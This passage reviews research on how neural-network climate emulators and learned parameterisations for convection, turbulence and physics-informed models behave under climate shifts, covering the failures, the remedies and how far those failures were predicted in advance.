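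The emulator did well at three times the reference carbon dioxide level, which it had never received as input. It also did well near the surface when carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year for 70 years. When carbon dioxide is quadrupled in a single step in SHiELD, the ocean takes years to warm, and the lower atmosphere warms gradually along with it. In the same test, the emulator's atmosphere shifted almost immediately to its climate under quadrupled carbon dioxide. According to the 2026 paper, the shift took roughly 90 days in the lower atmosphere and less than 15 in the stratosphere. The emulator's atmosphere gained energy much faster than energy was flowing into it, which is physically impossible.

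Clark and colleagues suggest this happened because each level of carbon dioxide in the training data always came with the same climate. The network could therefore use the carbon dioxide level to identify which climate to reproduce, largely without computing how the atmosphere changes in six hours.

The emulator's ocean warmed at a realistic rate only because errors in its heat flows cancelled. One of these errors was in the infrared radiation leaving the ocean, which was 5 to 10 watts per square metre too high. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, so near 294 K each extra degree adds about 5.8 watts per square metre. The excess radiation would therefore require a sea 0.9 to 1.7 K warmer than the reference simulation's, but the emulator's sea was never that much too warm.

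### Changing carbon dioxide and nothing else

The researchers then ran a cleaner test. They repeatedly gave the emulator the same atmosphere, changing only the carbon dioxide, and recorded the radiation it predicted. In SHiELD, only two flows respond noticeably. Less infrared escapes to space, and more reaches the ground. The emulator got both roughly right, even beyond its training range. But its predictions also changed for sunlight at the surface and infrared emitted by the surface, neither of which should depend directly on carbon dioxide.

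This is the emulator's version of the sensitivity test in the two-number example, and it takes far less computation than a ten-year simulation. If the researchers had run it before the abrupt quadrupling, they would have known that carbon dioxide affected the output in ways it should not, but not how quickly the atmosphere would jump.

In this test, the sunlight reflected to space in the main model correctly hardly changed with carbon dioxide. It did change in copies trained from other random starting weights, so the researchers attributed the main model's correct result to chance.

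They had also trained four models on the simulation in which carbon dioxide rises gradually, which provided a continuous range of levels instead of three. These models did no better after an abrupt quadrupling or in the radiation test. That fits the proposed explanation, because carbon dioxide and temperature still rose together in the new data. At this point the team speculated that a solution would require building more physics into the emulator.

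### Training on unrelated carbon dioxide and sea temperature

The 2026 paper tested both remedies, different data and more physics. Clark and colleagues ran nine new SHiELD simulations of five years each. In all of them the sea warmed by 1 K a year, while carbon dioxide followed

X(t) = 2ⁿ⁽ᵗ⁾ X₀,

with n drawn at random between −2 and 2 every 30 days. The central level X₀ was one, two or four times the reference level, so carbon dioxide could be anywhere from a quarter of the reference level to 16 times it, whatever the temperature of the sea.

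They then trained eight models on 90 years of data each, including some of these simulations for four of the models. Those four had 30 years of historical climate, 30 of equilibrium climates and 30 with random carbon dioxide. The other four had 45 years of historical climate and 45 of equilibrium climates. Two models in each group also had an energy constraint, which adjusts the temperature equally everywhere after each step so that the atmosphere gains only the energy that entered it. They trained each combination of data and constraint twice, from different random starting points.

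| Test | Earlier ACE2 models | New model without random-CO₂ data | New model with random-CO₂ data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed seas, CO₂ fixed at 1979 level | Air warms far too little | Air temperature reasonable, stratosphere too cold | Both accurate |
| Observed seas plus 4 K | Land cools, ocean air warms too little | Somewhat better | Typical error in air temperature 0.22 K |
| Seas warming steadily, CO₂ random | Air temperature follows CO₂ | Smaller errors, stratosphere too cold | Accurate |
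| CO₂ quadrupled at once, slab ocean | Near-instant jump to the final climate | Slower jump, wrong climate even after ten years | Right speed and right final climate |

The middle column shows that mixing historical and equilibrium data in an updated network already helps, so the new simulations account only for the difference between the last two columns. That difference is still large, and it is not due to more data.

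The energy constraint mattered much less than the new simulations. Without those simulations, the constraint slowed the jump after carbon dioxide quadrupled, but the speed was still wrong. With them, models approximately conserved energy even without the constraint. So the earlier guess that the emulator needed more built-in physics was mostly wrong for these tests.

Clark and colleagues traced one failure to a specific step inside the emulator. After carbon dioxide quadruples, global rainfall should fall slightly at first. In ACE2-SOM it fell by nearly 1 mm a day, about ten times too much. They explain that the atmosphere was taking up water far too quickly and the hand-written correction for the water budget reduced rainfall to compensate, so rainfall changed in the right direction for the wrong reason. They could explain the failure this precisely because engineers had written the correction.

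### How much the repair establishes

The improvement is evidence that the training data caused the failures but, as in the two-number example, it does not show which wrong rule the old networks had learned.

Carbon dioxide also covered a wider range in the new simulations than in the old data, and it sometimes changed suddenly. Clark and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in the stratosphere to the wider range, and they credit the sudden changes for the realistic speed of the stratosphere's response. A stricter test of the correlation explanation would have kept carbon dioxide within its old range, changed it gradually, and broken only its link with sea temperature.

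Some of the tests had also become more like the training data, which included seas up to 5 K warmer than normal and a new level of carbon dioxide every month. Those conditions are much like a sea 4 K warmer or a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, so the repair worked largely by bringing the test conditions into the training distribution. Methane, other greenhouse gases and airborne particles remain outside it, because the emulator takes carbon dioxide as an input but none of these.

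Confusion between the two inputs cannot fully explain ACE2's errors either. Clark and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of emulators trained on ERA5 without carbon dioxide as an input. ArchesWeatherGen-V2 and DLESyM responded more realistically to a uniformly warmer sea than a version of ACE2 did. Since that version had no carbon dioxide input, something else about the network or its training must have contributed to its errors.

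CAMulator, an emulator of the US Community Atmosphere Model, gives a further reason to look beyond carbon dioxide. Its developers, William Chapman and colleagues, reported in 2025 on tests with seas 2 K and 4 K warmer. When the seas were warmer than those in its training data, it was too cold at high latitudes, particularly in the northern winter. The developers suspected this was because it lacked land and sea ice that could respond to the warming.

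The repaired ACE model also failed in a way that nobody had predicted. The team used it to simulate 1,000 years in each of four constant climates. In year 506 of one run, the water in the stratosphere almost vanished within a year, and the global air temperature then rose by 1.6 K over about eight years. Comparisons with the other models suggested that neither the random-CO₂ data nor the energy constraint was the main cause, and the researchers do not know what caused the failure. The carbon dioxide level and the sea ice cycle were constant throughout, so a mismatch between inputs can't explain it. An account of the network's internal steps would be more useful here than in any of the other cases, because no obvious gap in the training data explains the failure.

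### Sending carbon dioxide through a known pathway

Simulations with random carbon dioxide can only come from a physics-based model, since nobody can rerun the 20th century with a different atmosphere. An emulator trained on the observational record needs another remedy. Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, propose one called ReRoute. Let x be the state of the atmosphere, s the carbon dioxide level, z the other inputs and G the trained network. ReRoute replaces the usual prediction G(x, s, z) with

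f(x, s, z) = G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s).

The network now always receives the reference carbon dioxide level s₀, whatever the actual level s is. The actual level has an effect only through Γ, a fixed term that describes how a change from s₀ to s first acts on the atmosphere. The researchers then train the network a little further on its original data so that it adjusts to this arrangement.

For carbon dioxide, Yao and colleagues calculated Γ by running a standard radiation code on an average atmosphere at different carbon dioxide levels and storing the change in heating at each height. The change is proportional to log(s/s₀), so a quadrupling has exactly twice the effect of a doubling. Γ covers only the immediate heating and the matching changes in infrared radiation. The network still has to predict how these affect winds, clouds and rain.

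They first checked the idea on a problem with a known solution, a substance that drifts at speed c and spreads out at rate D:

∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = D∇²u.

In the training data, c and D were almost perfectly correlated (0.989), much as carbon dioxide and sea temperature are. The researchers then tested the networks on combinations of c and D far from that pattern. The ordinary network's average error after 100 steps was 0.0784. Routing D through a known pathway reduced it to 0.0130, and routing both c and D reduced it to 0.0082.

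This check favors the method because the equation has an exact solution. Γ could therefore supply the exact effect of changing c and D at every step, whereas no such formula exists for the climate. With both c and D rerouted, the network only had to be accurate at one reference setting.

The climate tests started from the model that Clark and colleagues trained with the energy constraint but without random-CO₂ data. The error in the table is an average over 51 output variables, each rescaled so that different units are comparable.

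| Test | Original model | With ReRoute | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical seas and CO₂ | 0.0359 | 0.0327 | −9% |
| Historical seas, fixed CO₂ | 0.0311 | 0.0330 | +6% |
| CO₂ quadrupled at once | 0.1619 | 0.1324 | −18.2% |
| CO₂ random | 0.1135 | 0.0775 | −31.8% |

ReRoute helped most when the relationship between the inputs was furthest from usual. It did not help in the milder test with fixed carbon dioxide, where the original model was already accurate. Even with ReRoute, the error after carbon dioxide quadrupled was about four times as large as under historical conditions, though part of this gap may arise because 90-day runs average out less of the weather.

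They also applied ReRoute to ACE2 trained on ERA5 and held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level. The original emulator became much cooler over most of the globe, while the version with ReRoute barely cooled. This result can't be checked against observations, and it follows largely from the design, because a network that can't receive the carbon dioxide level can't use it as a shortcut for land warming. An emulator that ignored carbon dioxide would also pass this test. A better sign is that ReRoute improved the simulation of the actual climate, reducing the number of tropical cyclones from 49.8 a year to 43.6, closer to the 40.3 in ERA5.

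The method is supported by a proof that the effect of changing one input can in some cases be worked out from observations and a known pathway. The proof's core argument has been checked by computer. Among other things, it requires that the pathway carry the input's whole direct effect and add the same amount in every state. This is only approximately true for carbon dioxide. Any direct effect that Γ leaves out will still be in the training data, and the network may attribute it to the remaining inputs, such as sea temperature.

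To improve the emulator's behaviour under distribution shift, ReRoute builds in physicists' knowledge of how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation. This is knowledge about the atmosphere rather than the network, and the researchers did not need to find out how the network had been using its carbon dioxide input.

### A small change everywhere at once

In *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) came closest to making a prediction in advance. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses into rain, and globally this roughly balances the heat the atmosphere radiates away. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat radiated away, so rainfall should drop within about ten days, before the sea has time to warm.

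This balance operates in today's climate and adjusts within about a week. Quadrupling carbon dioxide changes the heating of the lower atmosphere by only about 0.1 K a day, less than ordinary weather does. Mahesh and colleagues therefore expected an emulator trained on the present climate to predict the rainfall response correctly, even for carbon dioxide levels with no recent precedent.

The researchers used an early version of ACE that has no carbon dioxide input. At every six-hour step, a physics-based radiation code calculated the extra heating that the new carbon dioxide level would cause, and the researchers added this to the emulator's temperatures. The standard version of ACE did not respond correctly.

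The researchers suspected the emulator's design, because the network uses information from the whole globe to predict rainfall in each place. Storms in the training data change local temperatures by much more than 0.1 K, but never by the same amount everywhere at once, so only the global pattern was new. The researchers rebuilt the emulator so that rainfall and evaporation in each place depend only on the air above a three-by-three patch of grid cells centred there, and trained it on the same data. Averaged over 96 one-month runs, the global changes in rainfall and evaporation now agreed with the physics-based model in direction and size.

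It also passed a simpler test, with an artificial heating for which the researchers could calculate the correct rainfall response from first principles, so the agreement is less likely to be a coincidence. The regional pattern was less accurate, and the physics-based model gave a larger increase in rainfall over land than the emulator did.

Here an explanation of the network itself led to a successful repair without new data. But it concerned the network's architecture, which its designers already knew, and it came after the failure. Mahesh and colleagues describe it as speculation prompted by trial runs.

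The repaired emulators of Clark and colleagues still used a network that mixes information globally, yet they predicted the rainfall response correctly once their training data included sudden worldwide changes in carbon dioxide. Global mixing therefore does not rule out a correct response. It seems to matter when the training data contain no uniform changes, and either a more local design or more varied data can make up for that. Clark and colleagues also point out that nobody has shown that the heating method works in long simulations where the sea responds, and that it leaves out fast changes in clouds.

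### What looking inside could add

These diagnoses came from knowing the training data, changing inputs and watching outputs, and applying physics. The radiation test exposed an error only because the researchers knew that the infrared radiation a surface emits depends on its temperature and not on the gas above it.

Carbon dioxide is a single number that researchers can change at will, so the simplest way to learn what it does is to change it. The researchers did not need to trace it through the network's layers. Language models rarely have a single input that controls one concept, which may explain why researchers put more effort into locating concepts inside them.

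As early as 2024, Watt-Meyer and colleagues warned that an emulator would have to train on simulations of altered climates before anyone could expect it to simulate long-term climate change. They were right, but they did not specify that land would cool or that the atmosphere would jump to a new climate within weeks. Researchers learned of both behaviors from trial runs.

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), Theodore MacMillan and Nicholas Ouellette applied sparse autoencoders to GraphCast, a weather forecasting network from Google DeepMind. They found features that correspond to tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), the seasons and sea ice extent. When they changed the strength of a cyclone feature, the hurricanes in the forecast changed in a physically consistent way. This is evidence that the feature affects the forecast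 rather than just correlating with storms.

Their experiments concern the present climate, and a feature's label could fail in a warmer one. For example, a feature that is active where there is sea ice might be tracking the ice, low temperatures or the location. In today's Arctic these usually occur together, much as carbon dioxide and sea temperature do in ACE's training data. If the ice melted, they would no longer occur together, and the three interpretations imply different predictions about whether the feature would be active over open water near the pole. A researcher could write down those predictions now, using only familiar weather, and then test them by running the network on output from a physics-based simulation of a warmer Arctic.

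## Neural networks for clouds and convection in a warmer climate

ACE and similar emulators replace a climate model's whole atmosphere. A more cautious approach keeps the physics-based model and uses machine learning to replace one component. Climate models usually divide the atmosphere into cells 10 to 100 km wide, too coarse to represent individual storm clouds. Storms still carry heat and moisture upwards, so the model needs a parameterisation, a component that estimates their effect from the conditions in each cell.

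A learned parameterisation is a neural network that does this job. At every time step, the climate model gives it the temperature and humidity at each height in one column of air, and a few surface conditions. The network returns the rates at which convection heats and moistens the air at each height. The climate model combines these with the effects of the winds to get the column's next state. The training data come from computationally intensive simulations that are detailed enough to contain storms.

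In *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-Driven Models of Convection*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks for convection on a simulated ocean-covered planet, then tested them on the same planet with a surface 4 K warmer. In the tropics, the networks made extremely large errors, such as overestimating convective moistening fivefold. One network failed even though its design forced it to conserve mass and energy almost exactly.

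### Humidity leaves the training range

The main cause is that saturation humidity, the most water vapour that air can hold, rises by about 7% for each degree of warming. Specific humidity, the grams of vapour in a kilogram of air, tends to rise with it. Relative humidity, which is specific humidity as a share of the saturation value, changes little.

Suppose the most humid air in the training data holds 20 g/kg of water vapor and would saturate at 25 g/kg. Four degrees of warming multiplies the saturation value by 1.07⁴, or about 1.31.

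| Warming | Saturation humidity | Specific humidity | Relative humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 g/kg | 20.0 g/kg | 80% |
| 4 K | 32.8 g/kg | 26.2 g/kg | 80% |
| 8 K | 43.0 g/kg | 34.4 g/kg | 80% |

A network that takes specific humidity as input now receives 26.2 g/kg, although it was never trained on values above 20 g/kg, while one that takes relative humidity still receives 80%.

Other results fit this explanation. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier network that worked at 1–2 K of warming but made large errors at 4 K. It also cites two networks that worked well in a warmer climate, one for ocean currents and one for classifying thunderstorms. Both may have relied mostly on velocities, which warming hardly changes.

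### Three changes to the inputs

*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, first posted in 2021 and published in 2024, turns this diagnosis into a repair. It replaces three inputs with quantities whose distributions stay nearly the same as the climate warms:

- Relative humidity replaces specific humidity.
- The buoyancy of an imagined plume of air rising from near the surface replaces temperature. It measures how strongly the plume would keep rising at each height.
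- The heat that evaporation carries off the surface is rescaled by how far the air near the surface is from saturation. The result depends mainly on the wind.

To avoid tuning these choices to the final test, Beucler and colleagues ranked the candidates by how well they transferred from a simulation 4 K colder than the present climate to one with a present-day climate. They then trained networks on the cold simulation and tested them on one 4 K warmer than the present, a gap of 8 K. The errors below are mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴.

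| Model trained on the cold climate | Error on held-out cold data | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, ordinary inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, new inputs | 295 | 671 |
| Neural network, ordinary inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network, new inputs | 169 | 422 |

A network trained directly on the warm climate had an error of 362, so the new inputs removed most of the extra error caused by the shift to a warmer climate. In the warm tropics, just switching the humidity input to relative humidity cut the error by a factor of five to ten.

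Accuracy in the cold climate would have been a misleading guide to accuracy in the warm one. Of the two models with ordinary inputs, the neural network was much better than linear regression in the cold climate but nearly three times worse in the warm one. The network's warm-climate error grew as it continued training on cold data. Dropout and batch normalisation, two standard measures against overfitting, raised the error further, to 3,225.

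This was a successful forecast, since the physical argument and the ranking came before the test at +4 K. But anyone who knew the network's inputs and how saturation humidity depends on temperature could have made it without knowing what the network does internally.

The new inputs helped less with a shift they were not designed for. When Beucler and colleagues moved the cold-trained networks from the ocean planet to one with continents, the new inputs cut the error from 1,098 to 297, but linear regression with ordinary inputs had a lower error of 242. For networks trained on the warm ocean planet, the new inputs cut the error only from 1,354 to 1,241. Adding dropout and batch normalisation to the new inputs reduced the errors to 224 and 567, respectively.

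### How local the learned mapping became

To find out why the new inputs work, Beucler and colleagues used SHAP, an attribution method based on game theory. It takes the difference between an output and its average and divides it among the inputs. For example, if a network predicts 5 units more heating than average, SHAP might attribute 3 of them to humidity near the surface and 2 to temperature higher up.

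In the network with ordinary inputs, temperature and humidity at almost every height in the lower atmosphere affected the heating at any given height. Some of this is physically plausible, because air rising from the surface influences the whole column. But humidity high up also seemed to affect moistening far below, which is harder to explain. Humidity at different heights tends to vary together, so the network may have learned correlations that are not causal. With the new inputs, heating at each height depended mainly on buoyancy and relative humidity at about the same height.

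Part of this locality comes from the inputs. Plume buoyancy at 5 km already includes near-surface conditions, so the formula supplies a connection that the network previously had to learn. SHAP also measures only how outputs depend on inputs, not the network's internal steps. Beucler and colleagues ran the analysis after they knew which network generalised better, and on networks trained in the warm climate, so it offers a plausible reason for the result but did not predict it.

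### Learning the inputs from data

Finding good inputs by hand takes expertise and a lot of trial and error. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) describes a network that learns them. At each of 30 heights, an encoder turns temperature and water content into three new numbers. Two go to a second network, which predicts the effects of convection. The third holds information that cannot be made to look alike in both climates.

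The training minimises

(1 − λ₁ − λ₂)·R + λ₁·P + λ₂·D.

R is the error in rebuilding the original inputs from the new numbers, P is the error in predicting convection in the present climate, and D is the difference between the new numbers' distributions in the present and warm climates. To calculate D for one of the new numbers, CERA sorts that number's values in each climate and averages the gaps between values of the same rank. If the values are 1, 2 and 3 in the present climate and 2, 3 and 4 in the warm one, D is 1.

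CERA therefore needs temperature and humidity from the warm climate, but not the convection that goes with them. Climate models could supply these inputs without a detailed simulation of future storms. Liu and O'Gorman tested CERA on a planet 4 K warmer, with five random starting points per method. The scores are average R² values.

| Inputs | Present climate | +4 K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.26 |
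| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA's advantage over the hand-made inputs is uncertain. When Liu and O'Gorman predicted the same combined quantities as Beucler and colleagues had, the two methods did about equally well at +4 K. CERA's results also varied more between random starts than those of the hand-made inputs, and it was weaker in the lowest part of the tropical atmosphere.

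An input can also have the same value in two climates even though the physical conditions differ in a way that matters. At +4 K, the network with hand-made inputs predicted too little rain throughout the tropics. This may be because air at 80% relative humidity contains about 31% more water after the warming, but the network receives the same 80%. In Beucler and colleagues' 2020 paper, rescaling the outputs as well, using the heat and moisture leaving the surface, improved the predictions further. CERA better matched the frequency of the most intense instantaneous rain rates, above 300 mm a day, but underestimated the frequency of rates between 40 and 300 mm a day.

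All of these tests compared predictions with stored simulations. Inside a climate model, a parameterisation's outputs change the atmospheric conditions it receives as input at the next step, and a network that does well on stored data can still make the model crash.

### Forecasting a crash from waves

Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, tried to predict such crashes before putting the network into a climate model. They suspected that the crashes begin with gravity waves, in which buoyancy makes air move up and down. If the network adds heat at the wrong phase of a wave, it may strengthen the wave instead of letting it fade. The wave then pushes the simulation towards conditions outside the training data, where the network's outputs can become arbitrarily large.

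The forecast takes four steps:

1. Choose a typical state of the air column and calculate how much each of the network's outputs changes when each input changes slightly. These sensitivities form a matrix.
2. Combine the matrix with simplified equations for waves, which describe how rising air changes humidity and temperature and how temperature affects rising air.
3. For each wavelength, write the result as dv/dt = Tv, where v lists the small departures in humidity, heat and vertical motion, and T is a larger matrix that contains the network's sensitivities.
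4. Find the eigenvalues λ of T. Each describes a wave that grows or shrinks as e^(λt). The real part of λ is its growth rate, and the imaginary part gives its speed.

A wave that grows at a rate of 1 per day becomes about 1,100 times larger in a week, while one that grows at 0.001 per day becomes less than 1% larger. Brenowitz and colleagues treat growing waves that travel faster than 5 metres per second as the warning sign of a crash. Growing patterns that stayed in place did not cause crashes.

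They first applied this to a network that was known to crash a simulation after six days. Earlier work had stopped the crash by removing the inputs for temperature and humidity in the upper atmosphere. High humidity there is largely a result of convection, because storms carry moisture upward, but the network had apparently treated it as a cause of convection. This shortcut resembles ACE's use of carbon dioxide.

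| Upper-atmosphere inputs | Fastest growing wave | Outcome in the climate model |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crash |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | Not run |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | Not run |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

The analysis fits both known outcomes and predicts that removing only one of the inputs would not be enough. The study did not test that prediction.

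### A forecast tested in the climate model

The second case was a better test. Brenowitz and colleagues studied two networks of identical design trained on different versions of a storm simulation. One ran for years inside a climate model, while the other always crashed it within about two weeks. Removing the upper-atmosphere inputs did not help the second network, so the crashes had a different cause.

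At first the wave analysis found spurious growing waves, faster than 300 m/s, even for the stable network, because that network's sensitivities changed erratically with tiny changes in the input. So the researchers averaged the sensitivities over many randomly altered copies of the input. When the copies differed by about 1%, the unstable network had many waves that grew at around 1 per day and moved at 5–20 m/s, while the stable network had only a few slowly growing ones.

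The analysis also predicted that averaging the network's output over altered copies of each input would weaken the dangerous waves more as the copies differed more. The predicted growth rate fell from about 1 per day at 1% spread to 0.001 per day at 25%, and most of the dangerous waves disappeared near 16%. To test this, the researchers ran the climate model with the unstable network, averaging its output over 128 altered copies of each input. They tried five amounts of spread, with four starting dates for each. No run lasted more than 21 days at 15% spread or less, but the runs at 20% lasted much longer.

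This is a real forecast, and it was accurate about where the change would happen. That is impressive because the wave equations leave out the Earth's rotation, and this network's crashes began outside the tropics, where rotation matters a lot. Irreducibility is most plausible when a network's outputs alter its later inputs, as they do here, but the coarse question of whether the simulation would crash could still be answered with much less computation than running it.

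But the evidence comes from very few networks, and the researchers chose the air column for the second analysis by tracing an actual crash to its origin. Someone with a new network would not know which column to examine. Brenowitz and colleagues also do not recommend altering the inputs as a general fix, because a large spread takes the network outside its training data.

The forecast uses only the network's sensitivities, which one could measure by changing its inputs, as in the two-number example. The rest of the explanation concerns the atmosphere around the network. The forecast was possible because the crash starts with small disturbances to familiar conditions, where sensitivities are informative. Sensitivities would be much less useful for predicting the network's behavior once the simulation has left the training range.

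### Which layer to retrain for a new flow

Research on turbulence examines the internals of these networks in more detail. Simulations of turbulent fluids also need a parameterisation for swirls smaller than the grid, and a network trained on one flow often fails on another. A common remedy is retraining a few of its layers on a little data from the new flow. Most practitioners retrain the last layers, because experience with networks trained on photographs suggests that early layers learn general features and late layers learn details specific to the dataset.

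Subel, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*, found that the opposite worked better for turbulence. They used three pairs of flows. In one pair, the new flow had a Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent a flow is) 100 times higher. For each pair, they retrained an 11-layer network with a tenth as much data as in the original training, trying every combination of one, two or three hidden layers. The best single layer to retrain was always the second. For the pair in which the original flow was fading and the new one was driven by a steady force, retraining layer 10 was as bad as not retraining at all.

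Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different lengths, suggested why. Each layer slides small filters across the flow, and a filter multiplies each wave by a fixed factor. A filter that averages three neighbouring points, for example, multiplies a wave by

(1 + 2 cos k) / 3,

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength in grid points. The factor is close to 1 for very long waves and exactly 0 for waves three points long. Such a filter is called low-pass, because it keeps large structures and removes small ones.

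All three new flows differed from the old ones in their large structures. Retraining layer 2 turned a few almost inactive filters into low-pass filters, which changed the network's activations at large scales. Retraining layer 10 left the activations at those scales almost unchanged. Subel and colleagues describe this analysis as post hoc, since it compares networks before and after retraining.

They also propose a test, run before retraining, that changes a layer's weights slightly in random directions and measures the error on data from the new flow. If the error stays low and varies smoothly, the layer should be easy to retrain. The early layers did best on this test in all three cases, but the researchers already knew that those layers were the best ones to retrain. The test also needs correct answers for the new flow, so it predicts which repair will work rather than how the original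 network will fail.

*Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a simplified ocean, moving a network from round eddies to larger eddies and to narrow jets. On the new flows, the waves in the network's activations were too weak from the early layers onwards, as were those in its output. Retraining only the second layer, with 2% or 10% as much data as the original training, reduced this shortfall. This supports the earlier advice, but Darman and colleagues did not retrain any other layer for comparison.

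They also found that a common score, the correlation between predicted and true values, hardly dropped for the upper ocean on new flows, although the error in the waves revealed the failure. Measuring the activations requires only inputs from the new flow, so weak waves there might serve as an early warning. So far they have been used only to explain failures that were already known.

### Using the seasons as a rehearsal

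Testing a network across seasons is a much simpler way to judge it before the climate changes. Summer is warmer and usually damper than winter, so a network trained on winter and tested on summer faces a shift somewhat like global warming. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) asked whether this test predicts how well a network handles real climate change.

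They tried up to 200 network designs, which varied in depth, width and training settings, on the ERA5 weather record. Each predicted monthly rainfall from air temperature, water vapour and the height of a pressure level. They trained each design on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, and separately trained it on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs with lower errors in the warmer season also had significantly lower errors in 2019–2025.

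The test does not require examining a network's internals or simulating the future climate, which makes it a strong rival to the methods above. But it ranks designs rather than individual trained networks, and it does not identify what will go wrong. The warming between the two periods was also far smaller than 4 K, and the seasonal networks trained on winters from all of 1979–2025, including later winters that a true forecast in 1988 could not have used. The study also does not compare the seasonal test with ordinary accuracy on 1979–1988, which might have ranked the designs just as well.

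Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that the correlation becomes unreliable when climate change creates little difference between the designs. They suggest checking for this in advance by comparing how much each shift raises the errors, but measuring how much climate change raises them requires results from the later period.

### When the size of a shift misleads

The same study used seasons to test seven designs of learned parameterisation, including the top five from a public competition. The researchers trained 336 networks, each on one season in one region, and tested them on the other seasons. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each network's error by that of a network trained on the test season. If a winter network has an error of 6 in summer and a summer network has an error of 4, the ratio is 1.5.

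For all seven designs, the ratio tended to rise with the statistical distance between the two seasons' inputs. The correlations were moderate, from 0.45 to 0.57 across the four regions and from 0.34 to 0.54 across the designs.

Distance alone sometimes predicted the wrong order of performance. For radiation, networks trained on winter did better in spring than in autumn, although spring was further from winter overall. Much of the difference came from the infrared radiation reaching the ground, which depends mainly on temperature and humidity, and spring is closer to winter in both. Knowing which inputs matter for which output therefore improves predictions of how well a network will perform. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues drew on physics for this knowledge, but an account of how the network computes its outputs could in principle supply it too, and would also cover cases where the network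 relies on the wrong inputs.

They then built this kind of knowledge into a model of radiation at the ground. A conventional physical formula, with 38 adjustable numbers and separate rules for clear and cloudy skies, held up best when trained on summer data and tested on other seasons, but it was the least accurate on summer itself. They kept the formula's division into cases but replaced each rule with a small neural network that receives only the inputs relevant to that case. The combination was more robust than the other neural networks and much more accurate on summer data than the formula. They had to choose the cases and inputs by hand, which limits the method to processes that physicists already understand well enough to divide into cases.

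## Extrapolation in physics-informed and equation-finding models

When physicists already know the equation that governs a system, they can train a network to satisfy it. A physics-informed neural network takes a position x and a time t and returns an estimate ũ(x, t) of some quantity there, such as temperature. The true solution u obeys an equation of the form

∂u/∂t + N(u) = 0,

where N(u) stands for the remaining terms, such as those for the spread of heat. Training minimises

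L = αL_u + βL_f,

where α and β are fixed weights. L_u is the average of |ũ − u|² at the starting time and at the edges of the region, where the researchers know the right values. L_f is the average of |∂ũ/∂t + N(ũ)|² at points sampled inside the region. It needs no solved examples, because software can differentiate the network and check whether the equation balances.

*VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating AI in physics, notes that such networks can in principle extrapolate where purely data-driven ones generally can't, but advises checking every case. Extrapolation can fail because L_f enforces the equation only at the sampled points. For example, the equation du/dt = −u with u = 1 at the start has the solution e^(−t). Suppose the sampled times run from 0 to 0.5. A network that follows e^(−t) up to 0.5 and then stays at 0.61 has zero training loss, as does one that follows e^(−t) forever.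 At t = 1, the first network gives 0.61, but the correct value is 0.37. The equation determines later values only for a function that also obeys it at later times, and the training doesn't require the network to do so.

### Two equations that extrapolate and two that don't

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks on four equations for times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them on times from 0.5 to 1. All four were essentially perfect in the training range. Beyond it, the networks for a diffusion equation and a diffusion-reaction equation stayed close to the true solutions. The networks for Burgers' equation, which describes a wave that steepens, and the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes a mixture separating into zones, did badly. In one run on Burgers' equation, the error rose from 0.003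 inside the training range to 0.53 outside it.

Once a network fitted the training range, adding layers, neurons, training time or sample points did not change the error outside it. This makes sense because the extra points all lay between 0 and 0.5, where the network already satisfied the equation, and a larger network can fit that range without being any more constrained beyond it.

To explain the difference between the equations, Fesser and colleagues applied Fourier analysis to the true solution at each moment. Suppose two of its waves have amplitudes of 6 and 3, and later 2 and 1. Both have faded, but their shares of the total are still two thirds and one third. If the later amplitudes were 2 and 2, the shares would have shifted towards the second wave. To measure such a shift, the researchers add up the shares from the longest wave to the shortest at each time, which gives running totals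 F₁ and F₂, and compute

W = Σ |F₁ − F₂|.

In the first case, W is 0. In the second, the running totals change from 2/3 and 1 to 1/2 and 1, so W is 1/6.

| Equation | What happens to the solution | Shares of each wave | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | One wave fades | Constant | Good |
| Diffusion-reaction | Five waves fade together | Constant | Almost perfect |
| Burgers' | A smooth wave steepens into a front | Shift | Poor |
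| Allen–Cahn | A smooth pattern sharpens into zones | Shift | Poor |

Earlier researchers had suspected that high frequencies (short waves) caused the poor extrapolation, since neural networks tend to learn long waves first. Fesser and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Most of the error in all four cases was in the long waves. Networks extrapolated almost perfectly on an equation whose solution contained waves about as short as those in the Allen–Cahn solution, but with constant shares. Networks designed to handle short waves better did no better on Burgers' equation, with errors of 0.54 to 0.80.

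### Whether the spectral account forecast anything

The researchers found the pattern in four equations whose results they already had, so for those it is an after-the-fact explanation. They then built new equations with constant shares and up to 20 waves, and networks large enough to fit the training range also extrapolated well on these, which is a modest predictive success. But they built no new equation with shifting shares to check that extrapolation would fail. Making a solution fade faster also increased the error, even though its shares stayed constant, so the shares don't fully explain the error.

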